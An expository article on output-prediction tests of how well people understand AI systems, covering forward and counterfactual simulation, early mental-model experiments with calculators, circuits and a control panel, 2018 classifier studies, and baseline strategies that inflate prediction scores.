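# Output-Prediction Tests of How Well People Understand AI Systems

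## What an output-prediction test is

In an output-prediction test, a person predicts what an AI system will do, and a researcher scores the prediction against what the system does. The person might read an email and say whether a spam filter will block it, or read a question and say how a chatbot will answer it. Researchers use these tests to find out how well people understand a system and whether an explanation of it helps them. The method is older than modern AI. In the early 1980s, psychologists asked users of pocket calculators similar questions.

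A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". A language model is a program that continues the text it receives, and a prompt is the text a user gives it. A feature attribution is an explanation that scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. For an email classified as spam, it might give a high score to the word "free". The target model is the system whose outputs the predictor tries to predict. The predictor is usually a person, but in some recent studies it is a second language model.

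### Mental models and the case for prediction

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works or behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report of the US National Research Council, describes it as knowledge that a user can "run" on a trial input to see the likely result before acting. The report contrasts this with rote knowledge, such as that of some users of a university computer system who had memorised a nearly meaningless string of commands for printing a file. They could print, but they couldn't use the string to work out what a different command would do.

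Prediction is part of what "mental model" means. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, compared how engineers and psychologists used the term and found a common core: people use mental models to describe a system, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. A researcher could test any of these abilities, and the obvious approach is to ask people to describe the system in their own words.

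People's descriptions of their mental models are unreliable evidence. Rouse and Morris cite air traffic controllers who had difficulty putting their "picture" of the traffic into words, and people who forecast the next values in a series of numbers but struggled to say how. Operators of a simulated industrial process explained what they would do in a given situation and then did something else. One reason may be that some mental models are spatial and get distorted when put into words. People may also give the answer they think the interviewer wants. The National Research Council report notes that most of the evidence that people had mental models at all came from their own accounts, which might be rationalisations after the fact.

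People are also poor judges of how well they can predict. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed 200 people 20 decisions by a simple program that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative. The participants predicted the program's decisions on new sentences, then rated how predictable they found it. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the share of predictions they got right (r = 0.05). Participants who saw the important words highlighted felt better able to predict the program than those who saw the same importance scores as bar charts, but they predicted no better. When the researchers added random noise to the program's word scores, participants predicted less accurately but found the program just as predictable.

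A questionnaire cannot replace a prediction test, but people's ratings of their own understanding are still somewhat informative. Once Schuff and colleagues took account of trust, time spent and other factors, people who rated their understanding higher made moderately more correct predictions. In an earlier experiment with an invented program that sorted coloured shapes, ratings also differed between more and less predictable versions. The researchers suspect that people reading restaurant reviews relied on their own sense of what is positive and mistook it for knowledge of the program.

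Questions about understanding are still useful alongside a prediction test. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), a guide to evaluating systems that explain themselves, calls the prediction task a "quick window" into a mental model. It advises researchers to collect a confidence rating and a written justification with each prediction, and to use more than one method because the methods can disagree. In one older experiment, people controlled a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) follows the advice closely. Its participants predicted whether a classifier would label each of eight inputs forged or authentic, rated their confidence from 0 to 6 and justified each answer in their own words.

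### Three prediction tasks

A hypothetical spam filter can illustrate the main forms of the test. The filter gives a message two points if it contains the word "free" and one point if it contains a link, and it blocks every message with two points or more. The predictor does not know this rule but has seen the filter handle some messages.

| Message | Points | Filter's output | What the message really is |
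|---|---|---|---|
| "Claim your free phone here" (with a link) | 3 | Block | Spam |
| "Are you free for lunch on Friday?" | 2 | Block | Harmless |
| "Your parcel is held, pay the fee here" (with a link) | 1 | Deliver | Spam |
| "Minutes of Tuesday's meeting" | 0 | Deliver | Harmless |

In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and says what the target model will output. A predictor shown the lunch invitation should answer "block", even though the invitation is harmless, because the task is to predict what the filter will do, including its mistakes.

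In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input and the model's output on it, then predicts the output on an edited or related input. Suppose the predictor learns that the filter blocked the message about the free phone, and then sees the same message without its link. The filter still blocks it, because "free" alone is worth two points. Someone who believes the link caused the block will say "deliver", while someone who suspects the word "free" will say "block". This item distinguishes between those two ideas, but the meeting minutes would not, because nearly any idea of how a spam filter works leads to the same answer. For this reason, Hoffman and colleagues ask researchers to give a clear rationale for the cases they choose.

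In success prediction, a person predicts only whether the model will be right or wrong. For the parcel message, the correct prediction is that the filter will get it wrong. Because the filter has only two possible outputs, a person who knows what the message really is can work out either prediction from the other. Predicting that it will deliver this scam, for example, amounts to predicting a mistake. With a language model, a person may be able to make one prediction but not the other. They may be confident that a model will get a long multiplication wrong without knowing which wrong number it will produce, or correctly predict its answer to a tax law question without knowing whether that answer is right.

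Success prediction helps people decide when to leave a task to the machine. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that a user may care not only how often a model is right but also "for which examples". If a model errs only where people err too, handing over control makes results no worse on average. If it errs on cases that people find easy, human supervision may always be worth keeping. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists predicting a model's failures, alongside predicting its outputs, as a way to measure a user's mental model.

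### Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal

The names "forward simulation" and "counterfactual simulation" come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, in which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a way to make interpretability research more rigorous. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They complained that researchers mostly relied on an attitude of "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare a type of model interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then build a better model of that type without checking whether people understood it. Researchers therefore couldn't tell whether one supposedly interpretable model was easier to understand than another.

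Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. This gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. A human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task, so that lay people can take part and researchers can recruit more participants. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such stand-ins most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated that type of model.

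The two simulation tasks belong to the human-grounded group, along with a simpler task in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output "regardless of the true output". They set this condition because they wanted to measure the explanation alone, and a good explanation of a bad decision should still let the reader predict that decision.

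Their counterfactual task differs from the one in most later studies. The person receives an explanation, an input and an output, and must say how to change the input so that the model gives a different, specified output. In the spam filter example, the person would have to say how to change the lunch invitation so that it gets through. Replacing "free" with "available" works, but so does deleting the whole message, which requires no knowledge of the filter. Each participant may also propose a different edit, and the researcher has to run the model on every one.

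Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for "related variants" of the task, and one variant became the usual form. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) supplied the edited input themselves and asked participants for the model's output on it, because this scales up more easily than collecting creative answers. All participants face the same items, and each item has one correct answer. However, participants no longer have to work out which part of the input matters. They only have to judge the effect of a given edit, and with two possible outputs a guess is right half the time if the items are balanced. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) change the task further by keeping a passage of text fixed and replacing the question about it with another, so the second input is related to the first but is not a small edit of it.

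Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which features a simplified task must share with a real one for its results to apply to the real one. Their taxonomy places prediction tests between laboratory proxies and real use, but this doesn't guarantee that people who predict a system well will also work well with it.

### Two senses of simulatability

Researchers call the quality that these tasks measure simulatability, a word with an older and stricter meaning. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The invented spam filter easily meets this definition because it has only two weights and a threshold. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, and notes that a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, may be enormous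 but still take only a few steps for any single input. No type of model is automatically simulatable under this definition, since a large enough set of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

In the behavioural sense, which Hase and Bansal adopt and output-prediction tests use, a model is simulatable to the degree that a person can predict its outputs. The person need not see the parameters or perform the model's calculations. A system can therefore be simulatable in one sense but not the other. A user who has never seen the spam filter's one-line rule may predict its outputs badly, while a neural network with billions of parameters may be impossible to calculate by hand but easy to predict on ordinary inputs. Because Lipton's sense concerns what a person could do with the whole model in view, a researcher can often judge it by inspecting the model. Judging the behavioural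 sense requires a test, and the result depends on who takes it and which inputs the researcher picks.

Both senses remain in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect a whole tree at once. *Proto-lm* (2023), which presents a language model with built-in explanations, uses both senses. It defines simulatability as a human's capacity to replicate a model's decision-making process, but measures the percentage of outputs that people replicate. Matching an output is weaker evidence of understanding than replicating the process, and researchers dispute whether correct predictions show a correct mental model.

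### What the score measures

The basic score is the one in *Proto-lm*, the share of items that the predictor gets right. Write M(x) for the target model's output on input x, and h(x) for the human's prediction of it. Over n test items,

accuracy = (number of items on which h(x) = M(x)) / n.

The formula does not use the input's correct label. Suppose a predictor expects the spam filter to block the message about the free phone and deliver the other three in the table. Only the prediction for the lunch invitation is wrong, so the accuracy is 3/4. A predictor who ignored the filter and correctly labeled each message as spam or not spam would score 2/4. Researchers therefore compare scores with those of baseline strategies that require no understanding of the target model.

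The same calculation works for the other tasks with small changes. In counterfactual simulation, the researcher compares the prediction for the edited input x′ with M(x′). In success prediction, the researcher compares a forecast of "right" or "wrong" with whether M(x) matches the correct answer. Strict equality works well for classifiers, which have few possible outputs, but less well for language models, because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

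A score of 3/4 can be evidence of how well a person predicts the filter. It is not evidence of whether an explanation helped, even if the person saw one, because they might have scored 3/4 without it. To measure how useful an explanation is, a researcher needs the simulatability gain, which is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. If a feature attribution that highlights "free" raises the person's score from 3/4 to 4/4, the gain is 1/4.

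High accuracy does not always come with a large gain. People may predict a very regular system almost perfectly from a few examples, which leaves an explanation little to add. With an erratic system, an explanation may produce a large gain while its readers still get many outputs wrong. Only the gain matters for Hong and Roth's study. Their predictor is a language model that answers once without the explanation and once with it, and the difference indicates how much useful information the explanation carries for that predictor. Measuring how well human users understand the target model requires human predictors.

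## Predicting calculators, circuits and a control panel in the early 1980s

In the early 1980s, psychologists studied people's mental models of pocket calculators, electric circuits and a made-up control panel, all much simpler than today's AI. The psychologists knew exactly how each system worked, so they could figure out in advance what someone with a particular wrong idea would predict, and then look for people who made that mistake.

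### Calculators and the moment of evaluation

Mayer and Bayman (1981) asked students to predict the outcome of sequences of key presses on a calculator. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, the students' predictions differed considerably, even though all of them had experience with calculators. They disagreed about when the calculator works out a result. Some predicted that it does so right after the user presses a number key, others after an operation key such as plus, and others after the equals key.

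The hypothetical key sequence 2 + 3 × 4 = shows how predictions can reveal these beliefs. A calculator with immediate execution carries out the waiting operation as soon as the user presses the next operation key. It adds 2 and 3 at the × key and shows 5, then multiplies 5 by 4 and shows 20. A calculator with operator precedence multiplies before adding, so it still shows 3 after × and ends with 2 + 12 = 14. The table gives the display that a person should predict after each key press under four beliefs.

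| Key | Evaluation at number keys | Evaluation at operation keys (immediate execution) | Evaluation only at equals, left to right | Operator precedence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| + | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| × | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| = | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 |

A diagnostic item is a test item for which rival mental models lead to different predictions. The first two key presses are not diagnostic, because all four beliefs lead to the same display. The final answer identifies only the people who expect operator precedence, because the other three beliefs all lead to 20. The display after × separates immediate execution (5) from operator precedence (3), but people who think the calculator waits for the equals key will also predict 3. To tell all four beliefs apart, a researcher needs predictions for at least three key presses, such as 3,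 × and =.

Even then, this sequence can't distinguish a belief in operator precedence from a belief that the calculator does nothing until the equals key and then multiplies before it adds, because both lead to the same predictions at every key. The sequence 2 × 3 + 4 = separates the two beliefs. A calculator with operator precedence can multiply as soon as the user presses +, so it shows 6, while a calculator that waits for the equals key still shows 3. Both show 10 after the user presses =.

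Each of these beliefs could be correct for some calculator. Some real calculators use immediate execution and others use operator precedence, so a researcher has to score the predictions against a particular machine.

Experienced users may have disagreed about something so basic because, as the National Research Council report suggests, people develop models that are good enough for their current goals. Someone who mostly does sums like 2 + 3 = will get 5 whichever belief they hold, so they have no reason to change it. The report also describes a student who concluded that the plus and equals keys did nothing, because pressing them caused no visible change in the display. In the table, the display stays at 2 when the user presses +, so this student would have predicted that key press correctly. Even someone who predicted every display correctly might have only what the report calls a surrogate,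 a model that gives the right outputs without showing how the machine produces them.

### Flowing water and moving crowds

People often explain electricity by analogy because they cannot see it work. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) studied two common analogies, one comparing electricity to water flowing through pipes and the other to a crowd moving through corridors. They wanted to know whether people reason with such analogies or only borrow their vocabulary, since a person can say that current "flows" without thinking about water. If people do reason with an analogy, they should do well on problems it makes easy and make mistakes where it obscures the answer.

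The test used four circuits. Each had either two batteries or two resistors (components that impede the current), connected in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side). Participants compared the current in each circuit with that in a simple circuit of one battery and one resistor. By Ohm's law, the current in the simple circuit is V/R, where V is the battery's voltage and R is the resistance. The table shows the correct answers, assuming identical batteries and resistors, and the answers that three ways of thinking should produce.

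| Circuit | Correct current | "More force, more flow; more drag, less flow" | Flowing water | Moving crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | 2V/R (more) | More | More | More |
| Two batteries in parallel | V/R (same) | More | Same | No clear answer |
| Two resistors in series | V/2R (less) | Less | Less | Less |
| Two resistors in parallel | 2V/R (more) | Less | Less | More |

The water analogy helps with batteries. A battery is like a reservoir, and the pressure at the outlet depends on the height of the water. Putting one reservoir on top of another doubles the height and so the pressure, while putting them side by side leaves both unchanged. But the analogy tends to mislead people about resistors, which correspond to narrow sections of pipe. People see two narrow sections as two obstacles and expect less flow, whether the sections are end to end or side by side.

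The crowd analogy helps with resistors because a resistor is like a gate. A crowd moves more slowly through two gates in a row than through one, but two gates side by side let through twice as many people. Batteries have no equally helpful counterpart in a crowd, so the analogy gives little guidance on how two batteries combine.

Because of these differences, Gentner and Gentner analysed which answers people got right and wrong as well as how many they got right. Someone who follows the water analogy as the table describes will get three of the four circuits right, and so will someone who follows the crowd analogy but guesses wrongly about parallel batteries. The two people miss different circuits, so researchers can infer how each one thinks about electricity from the errors but not from the total score.

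But a single mistake is weak evidence. A person who says that parallel resistors reduce the current may be thinking of water, or may believe that more drag means less flow. The parallel batteries distinguish between these explanations, because only the water analogy leads to the correct answer there.

The first experiment began with 36 high school and college students who knew little physical science. They judged whether the current and voltage in each circuit would be greater than, equal to or less than those in the simple circuit. Afterwards they described how they thought about electricity and marked, for each problem, whether they had imagined a flowing fluid, moving objects or something else. Gentner and Gentner compared seven people who had consistently imagined a fluid with eight who had consistently imagined moving objects. They also required the fluid group to answer two questions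 about real water systems correctly, since people who don't know how water behaves can't use it to draw the right conclusions about circuits.

The fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse. Gentner and Gentner report F(1,13) = 4.53 for this interaction between analogy and component and call it significant at the 5% level. The result is borderline at best, because the conventional cut-off for a sample of this size is about 4.67. No other effect was significant, so neither group was reliably better overall, and comparing total scores would have missed the difference between them.

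The comparison also leaves out 21 of the 36 participants, so it gives little evidence about people who switch analogies between problems, who may be the majority. The participants had also chosen their own analogies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. One interview suggests that the analogy itself matters. A participant who was thinking of water predicted that parallel resistors would reduce the current, reasoning that the two branches act as "one big pipe". The experimenter then suggested imagining a crowd, and the same person quickly worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through.

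In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner assigned the analogies themselves. They taught each of 18 students Ohm's law and one of three models. Seven learned a crowd model in which mice ran along a race course while a loudspeaker, representing the battery, shouted encouragement. Six learned a water model with a pump as the battery, and five learned one with a reservoir as the battery. Gentner and Gentner expected the crowd group to do best on parallel resistors and the reservoir group to do best on parallel batteries.

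The results for resistors mostly fitted the expectation. When participants compared the current through parallel resistors with that through a single resistor, 93% of the crowd group's answers were "equal" or "greater", against 63% for the two water groups combined. This measure was lenient because it accepted "equal". On a second task, where only "greater" counted, the crowd group again led, with 71% against 50% for the pump group and 40% for the reservoir group, but these differences were not significant.

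The prediction about batteries failed. The reservoir group should have found the problem of parallel batteries easiest, but it did worst on the second task. One of its five people correctly said that parallel batteries give the same voltage as one battery, compared with two of six in the pump group and six of seven in the crowd group.

Gentner and Gentner suspect that the participants did not understand water. They had not screened people for this in the second experiment, and the reservoir group answered only 35% of the questions about water flow correctly. Many people think water is strong at the source and weakens along the pipes, and they make the same mistake about electric current. If so, participants may well have reasoned about current from a mistaken idea of water. Gentner and Gentner also note that a one-page description may not persuade anyone to adopt a new model.

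Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known. Neither accounts for the crowd group's success with batteries, since that group scored just as poorly (32%) on questions about its own analogy. With groups of five to seven people, chance may also have affected the results. The experiments give some support to the idea that errors reveal a person's model, but they are too small to show how reliably errors do so.

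People learning to use word processors showed a similar pattern of errors. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* describes how new users often compared a text editor to a typewriter. Douglas and Moran (1983) found that these users easily learned the actions that worked the same way on a typewriter but kept making mistakes with those that didn't, such as using the return key. Carelessness alone would have caused mistakes with both kinds of action.

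### Operating an unfamiliar control panel

A person's mental model can also affect how they operate a device, even if nobody asks them for a prediction. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to use a small control panel with a power switch, a selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned that the panel controlled a "phaser bank", a starship weapon from the television series *Star Trek*, and studied a diagram of its parts.

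In this fictional system, power flows from the ship to an energy booster and then to a main and a secondary accumulator, which store it. The selector connects one accumulator to the phaser bank, and pressing that accumulator's button fires the phasers and makes the light flash. The other lights show whether the ship's power, the booster and the main accumulator are working. The secondary accumulator has no light. The model group had to answer every question in a quiz about the system correctly before continuing.

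Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. In a malfunction, the operator had to switch to the other accumulator or, if nothing could work, report a fault and shut the panel down. Kieras and Bovair tested everyone right after training, tested them again with an invitation to simplify the procedures, and tested them once more about a week later.

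Across the three tests, the model group followed a correct procedure 80% of the time and the rote group 67%. The model group also used shortcuts on 10% of trials, compared with 2% for the rote group, though only a quarter of the trials allowed one. In one of those trials, the booster had failed. The training had taught people to choose an accumulator and press its button before reporting a fault. But the booster light stays dark when the power is turned on, so someone who knows that all the power passes through the booster can report the fault immediately.

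The training did not include the shortcuts, so they are better evidence of a mental model than the correct procedures. A person can carry out a memorised procedure without knowing why it works, as the rote group did on most trials. This is a general weakness of inferring a mental model from how someone operates a device. Kieras and Bovair scored actions rather than stated predictions such as "the light will stay off", and actions also depend on memory, habit and how much effort a person is willing to make.

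One malfunction shows how hard it can be to interpret an action. The main accumulator was working and its light was on, but the phaser bank was broken. After pressing the main button without success, a participant could work out that the secondary accumulator wouldn't help either, but 80% of the model group and 90% of the rote group tried it. Neither group handled this malfunction correctly more than about a fifth of the time, and a week after training the model group did so only 11% of the time.

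Kieras and Bovair think participants had merged the malfunction procedures into one rule, which was to try the assigned accumulator, then the other, then report a fault. The model group had passed a quiz on the system, so they had the knowledge to do better but apparently did not use it. But trying the second accumulator takes only a few seconds, and a person might do it just to be sure. Asking participants whether the secondary accumulator would fire the phasers would have distinguished those who expected it to work from those who were only checking.

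The two groups also made different kinds of mistakes. Giving up without pressing the first firing button made up 28% of the model group's errors and 5% of the rote group's. Knowing how the device worked seems to have made some people too quick to decide that it was broken. The rote group more often pressed a button that did not match the selected accumulator (11% of errors, compared with 2%), which makes no sense to anyone who knows how the parts connect. Kieras and Bovair conclude that the *Star Trek* story had not simply made people try harder, since the model group made one type of error far more often.

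The model group learned the ten procedures about 760 seconds faster in total, but they had already spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the model.

### Working out procedures without instruction

In Kieras and Bovair's second experiment, ten people had to work out how to make the light flash without having memorised any procedures, and they thought aloud as they worked. Five of them had learned the model. All five started with the main accumulator and needed 7.4 actions on average, and the minimum was 7. Four of the five in the rote group started with the secondary accumulator and took an average of 26 actions to find a procedure that needs only 5.

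The differences later disappeared. On their first run through the malfunctions, the rote group tried an average of 23.1 actions per situation and the model group 9.2. By its third run, the rote group needed only 8.2, about the same as the model group on its second. Anyone who tested the participants only at the end would have found that both groups operated the panel equally well, and would have missed the difference in how they reached that level.

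Over the first two runs, 89% of the model group's button presses made sense given how the system worked, compared with 50% of the rote group's. People in the rote group pressed buttons with the power off or with the selector in neutral. The model group talked about boosters and accumulators, while the rote group explained their actions as search strategies, such as working from left to right. Some people in the rote group suspected the experimenters of changing the rules.

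One person in the model group pressed a firing button before turning on the power, which counted as a nonsense action under the researchers' scoring. He explained that he wanted to see whether the accumulators still held a charge, a reasonable idea given what he had learned. Without his spoken explanation, the action would have looked like blind trial and error.

The model group had learned an entertaining story, the purpose of each part and how the controls connected to the parts, all together. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) describes a follow-up that separated the story from the connections. Thirty people again had to work out how to operate the panel. Some learned the connections without the story, from a diagram that replaced the phaser bank with a "pulser". Others learned the story and its invented physics, including "energon rings" that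 store energy, but not which control affected which part. The rest learned both or neither.

People who knew the connections tried an average of 6.3 actions, with or without the story, compared with 21.0 for people who did not know them. The story made no significant difference, which fits Kieras and Bovair's argument that the relevance of a mental model matters more than its depth. Among people who had not learned the connections, those with the story needed fewer actions (17.7 against 24.3), but each of these groups had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

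### Routine and novel problems

Kieras and Bovair expected a mental model to help only when people have to work something out. Almost anyone can make a phone call without knowing how the telephone network works, because the procedure is short and familiar. A model should be more useful when a device breaks down, or when someone wants to do something new with it or has forgotten the procedure.

Halasz and Moran (1983) found such a difference with calculators. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reports that they taught one group of students step-by-step procedures for standard calculations. Another group's instructions included an explanation of the registers and stacks where the calculator stores numbers. The two groups did equally well on standard problems, but the group with the explanation did better on novel ones, a benefit that a test of only standard problems would have missed.

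The control panel produced a similar but less clear-cut result. A week after training, the rote group carried out the normal procedure for the main accumulator correctly 95% of the time, and the model group 99%. When the secondary accumulator had failed and participants had to switch to the main one, the rote group succeeded 63% of the time and the model group every time. Both groups had learned a procedure for this malfunction, so it was not strictly novel, but they had practiced it much less than normal operation.

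A mental model doesn't help with every new problem. Schlager and Ogden (1986) taught students to search a database, using materials that included a mental model and a set of methods. The materials sped up learning for the types of query they covered, but students struggled with queries that differed from what they had learned. Someone who does badly on a novel item may therefore have a sound model that does not extend to it.

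## The first tests on machine-learning classifiers and what a guesser would score

The psychologists of the early 1980s worked out in advance which wrong idea would lead to which prediction. Researchers usually can't do this for machine-learning classifiers, because a classifier learns its behaviour from examples and even its developers may be unable to state the rule it follows. Three studies from 2018 instead counted how many of a system's outputs people predicted correctly. Such a count is hard to interpret, because someone who knows nothing about the system will also get some predictions right, often most of them.

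### Anchors and LIME

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) compared two ways of explaining a single output. The first, an anchor, is an if-then rule that almost always settles the output when it applies. For a program that labels film reviews, one anchor is that a review containing both "not" and "bad" gets the label "positive". If either word is missing, the rule doesn't apply and the reader learns nothing about the output. The second, LIME, is an earlier feature-attribution method by the same researchers that gives each word a weight for or against the output. Readers have to judge for themselves how far the weights apply to other inputs. Someone who sees that "not" counted as positive in "not bad" may wrongly expect the same in "not good".

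The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. One classifier estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. For each classifier, the students looked through ten outputs without explanations and then predicted ten new ones. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. Each student saw anchor explanations for one classifier and LIME explanations for the other. They also predicted a program's answers to questions about two images. Ribeiro and colleagues asked them to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

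After seeing one anchor, 93% to 100% of the students' predictions were correct, depending on the task, compared with 57.5% to 98% after one LIME explanation. Students also answered faster with anchors. But they chose which items to predict, and they made predictions for only 25% to 43% of the items after one anchor, compared with 54% to 89% after one LIME explanation. The two accuracy ranges therefore cover different sets of items.

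### Predicting answers to questions about images

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied visual question answering, in which a program answers a question about an image. Their program, called Vicki, chose from 1,000 possible answers. There were some odd patterns in its answers. For example, when asked about the colour of the grass, it gave the dominant colour in the picture, even if there was no grass.

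The researchers recruited 280 online workers. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 images, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly (success prediction), while others had to pick Vicki's exact answer (forward simulation). Some groups got feedback after every training item.

For forward simulation, the researchers paired the questions with random images. Earlier research had found that about 79% of such pairs make no sense, so a worker might have to predict what colour Vicki would give for an umbrella that wasn't there. These questions have no correct answer, so workers couldn't succeed by finding the correct answer and assuming Vicki would give it.

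| | Success prediction | Forward simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |
| Always giving one answer | 58.3% ("correct") | 13.4% ("no") |
| Giving Vicki's commonest answer to each question | n/a | 31.4% |

People clearly learned something about Vicki from fifty examples with feedback, but neither of two kinds of explanation made a significant difference, whether workers saw it throughout, only in training or only in the test. Some workers saw maps of the parts of the image that Vicki relied on, while others saw a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. One worker commented that Vicki could look at the right spot and still get the answer wrong.

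### Guessing from highlighted words

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, tested several feature attributions on two neural networks. One network labelled film reviews positive or negative, and the other sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. Online workers read a text with the 10 or 20 most important words highlighted, or with random words highlighted for comparison, then guessed the network's label. Nguyen collected 15,300 guesses.

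With film reviews, workers guessed correctly 80% to 87% of the time when an attribution method had chosen the words, and 52% of the time when the words were random. With newsgroup messages, they guessed correctly 74% to 79% of the time with the method's words and 62% with random ones. Accurate highlights could still mislead workers. The film network had learned to associate the names "quentin" and "clint" with good reviews. When these names were among the highlighted words in a negative review that the network had labelled positive, most workers guessed "negative".

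The workers guessed the network's outputs for the same texts that the highlights explained. Someone who sees "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted can tell that the output was probably "positive" without learning anything that would help them predict the output for the next review. The scores therefore show how well the highlights convey one output, which is a much weaker result than showing that people understand the network.

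Random highlights are also a poor substitute for a control condition with no highlights. On reviews that the network had labelled correctly, workers who saw ten random words guessed its label only 57% of the time. They would probably have done much better by ignoring the highlights and judging the review themselves. If the random words misled them, part of the gap between 52% and 87% reflects the harm from bad highlights rather than the benefit of good ones.

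The three studies differed in several ways that affect what their scores mean.

| | Explained items also used as test items? | Condition without explanations? | Could people decline to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | No | Yes, always first | Yes |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Yes, except in groups that saw explanations only in training | Yes, separate groups | No |
| Nguyen | Yes | No, only random highlights | No |

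Hase and Bansal, who designed a more tightly controlled test in 2020, wrote that no earlier study had compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them. This seems too strong, since Chandrasekaran and colleagues had groups that trained with and without explanations on images from the same sets. Ribeiro and colleagues also had a phase without explanations, but it always came first, so some of the later improvement could be due to practice.

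### Five baseline strategies

The table shows the expected scores of five baseline strategies. Here p is how often the person gets the task itself right, and m is how often the model does.

| Strategy | Expected score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random among k outputs | 1/k | 50% with two outputs, 0.1% with Vicki's 1,000 |
| Always give the commonest output | That output's share of all outputs | 13.4% for Vicki's "no" |
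| Give one's own answer (two outputs) | pm + (1 − p)(1 − m) | 78% if p = 0.9 and m = 0.85 |
| Assume that the model is right | m | 58.3% in success prediction for Vicki |
| Repeat the original output after an edit | Share of edits that leave the output unchanged | 80% if one edit in five changes it |

Giving one's own answer is the most troublesome of these, because people may do it without noticing. Suppose a person correctly labels 90% of emails as spam or harmless, a filter correctly labels 85%, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of emails and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5%. With only two labels, they also agree when both are wrong, so by giving their own answers the person predicts the filter's output correctly on 78% of emails without knowing anything about the filter.

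Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used the same formula in *Beyond accuracy* to compare people's mistakes with those of image classifiers. For two kinds of altered image, the mistakes overlapped little more than chance would predict, so independence can be a realistic assumption, though it won't always hold. Agreement rises to 95% if the person's mistakes all fall on messages that the filter also gets wrong, and falls to 75% if the two never get the same message wrong.

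The problem gets worse as models improve. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time and therefore agree on 90.5% of items. In a study of a very accurate model, people could predict its answers about 90% of the time just by being good at the task themselves.

In success prediction, participants who assume the model is right answer "right" every time. In forward simulation, they predict the correct answer each time, which scores m if the researcher shows them the answers. Otherwise, they have to rely on what they believe is correct, which amounts to giving their own answer.

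In counterfactual simulation, the obvious shortcut is to assume the edit made no difference. Participants who do this can score well because small edits often don't change a classifier's output. If a researcher tries to prevent this by using only edits that change the output, participants who notice can get every item right by always predicting the other output.

### Balancing the items

Researchers can remove much of the benefit of these strategies by choosing test items carefully. If the spam filter is right on exactly half of the chosen messages, a person who gives their own answer scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%. The score is the same for any value of p, so being good at the task no longer helps. Hase and Bansal also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each label, which brings the strategy of always guessing the most common output down to 50% too. In their counterfactual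 test, each edit had a 50% chance of leaving the output unchanged.

The calculation again assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the filter's. Suppose instead that the filter errs mostly on confusing messages, and the person is right on 95% of the messages the filter gets right but only 70% of those it gets wrong. A person who gives their own answer then scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5% on a balanced test, still well above 50%.

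A balanced test also differs from ordinary use. Hase and Bansal's classifiers were right on 81% to 83% of normal test inputs but on only half of the items that participants saw. An experienced user knows that a spam filter is usually right and sensibly assumes so when in doubt. That assumption is correct 85% of the time in everyday use but 50% of the time on the balanced test, so the test penalises a true belief about the filter. Researchers can tell participants about the balancing, as Hase and Bansal did, but participants then have to ignore useful knowledge.

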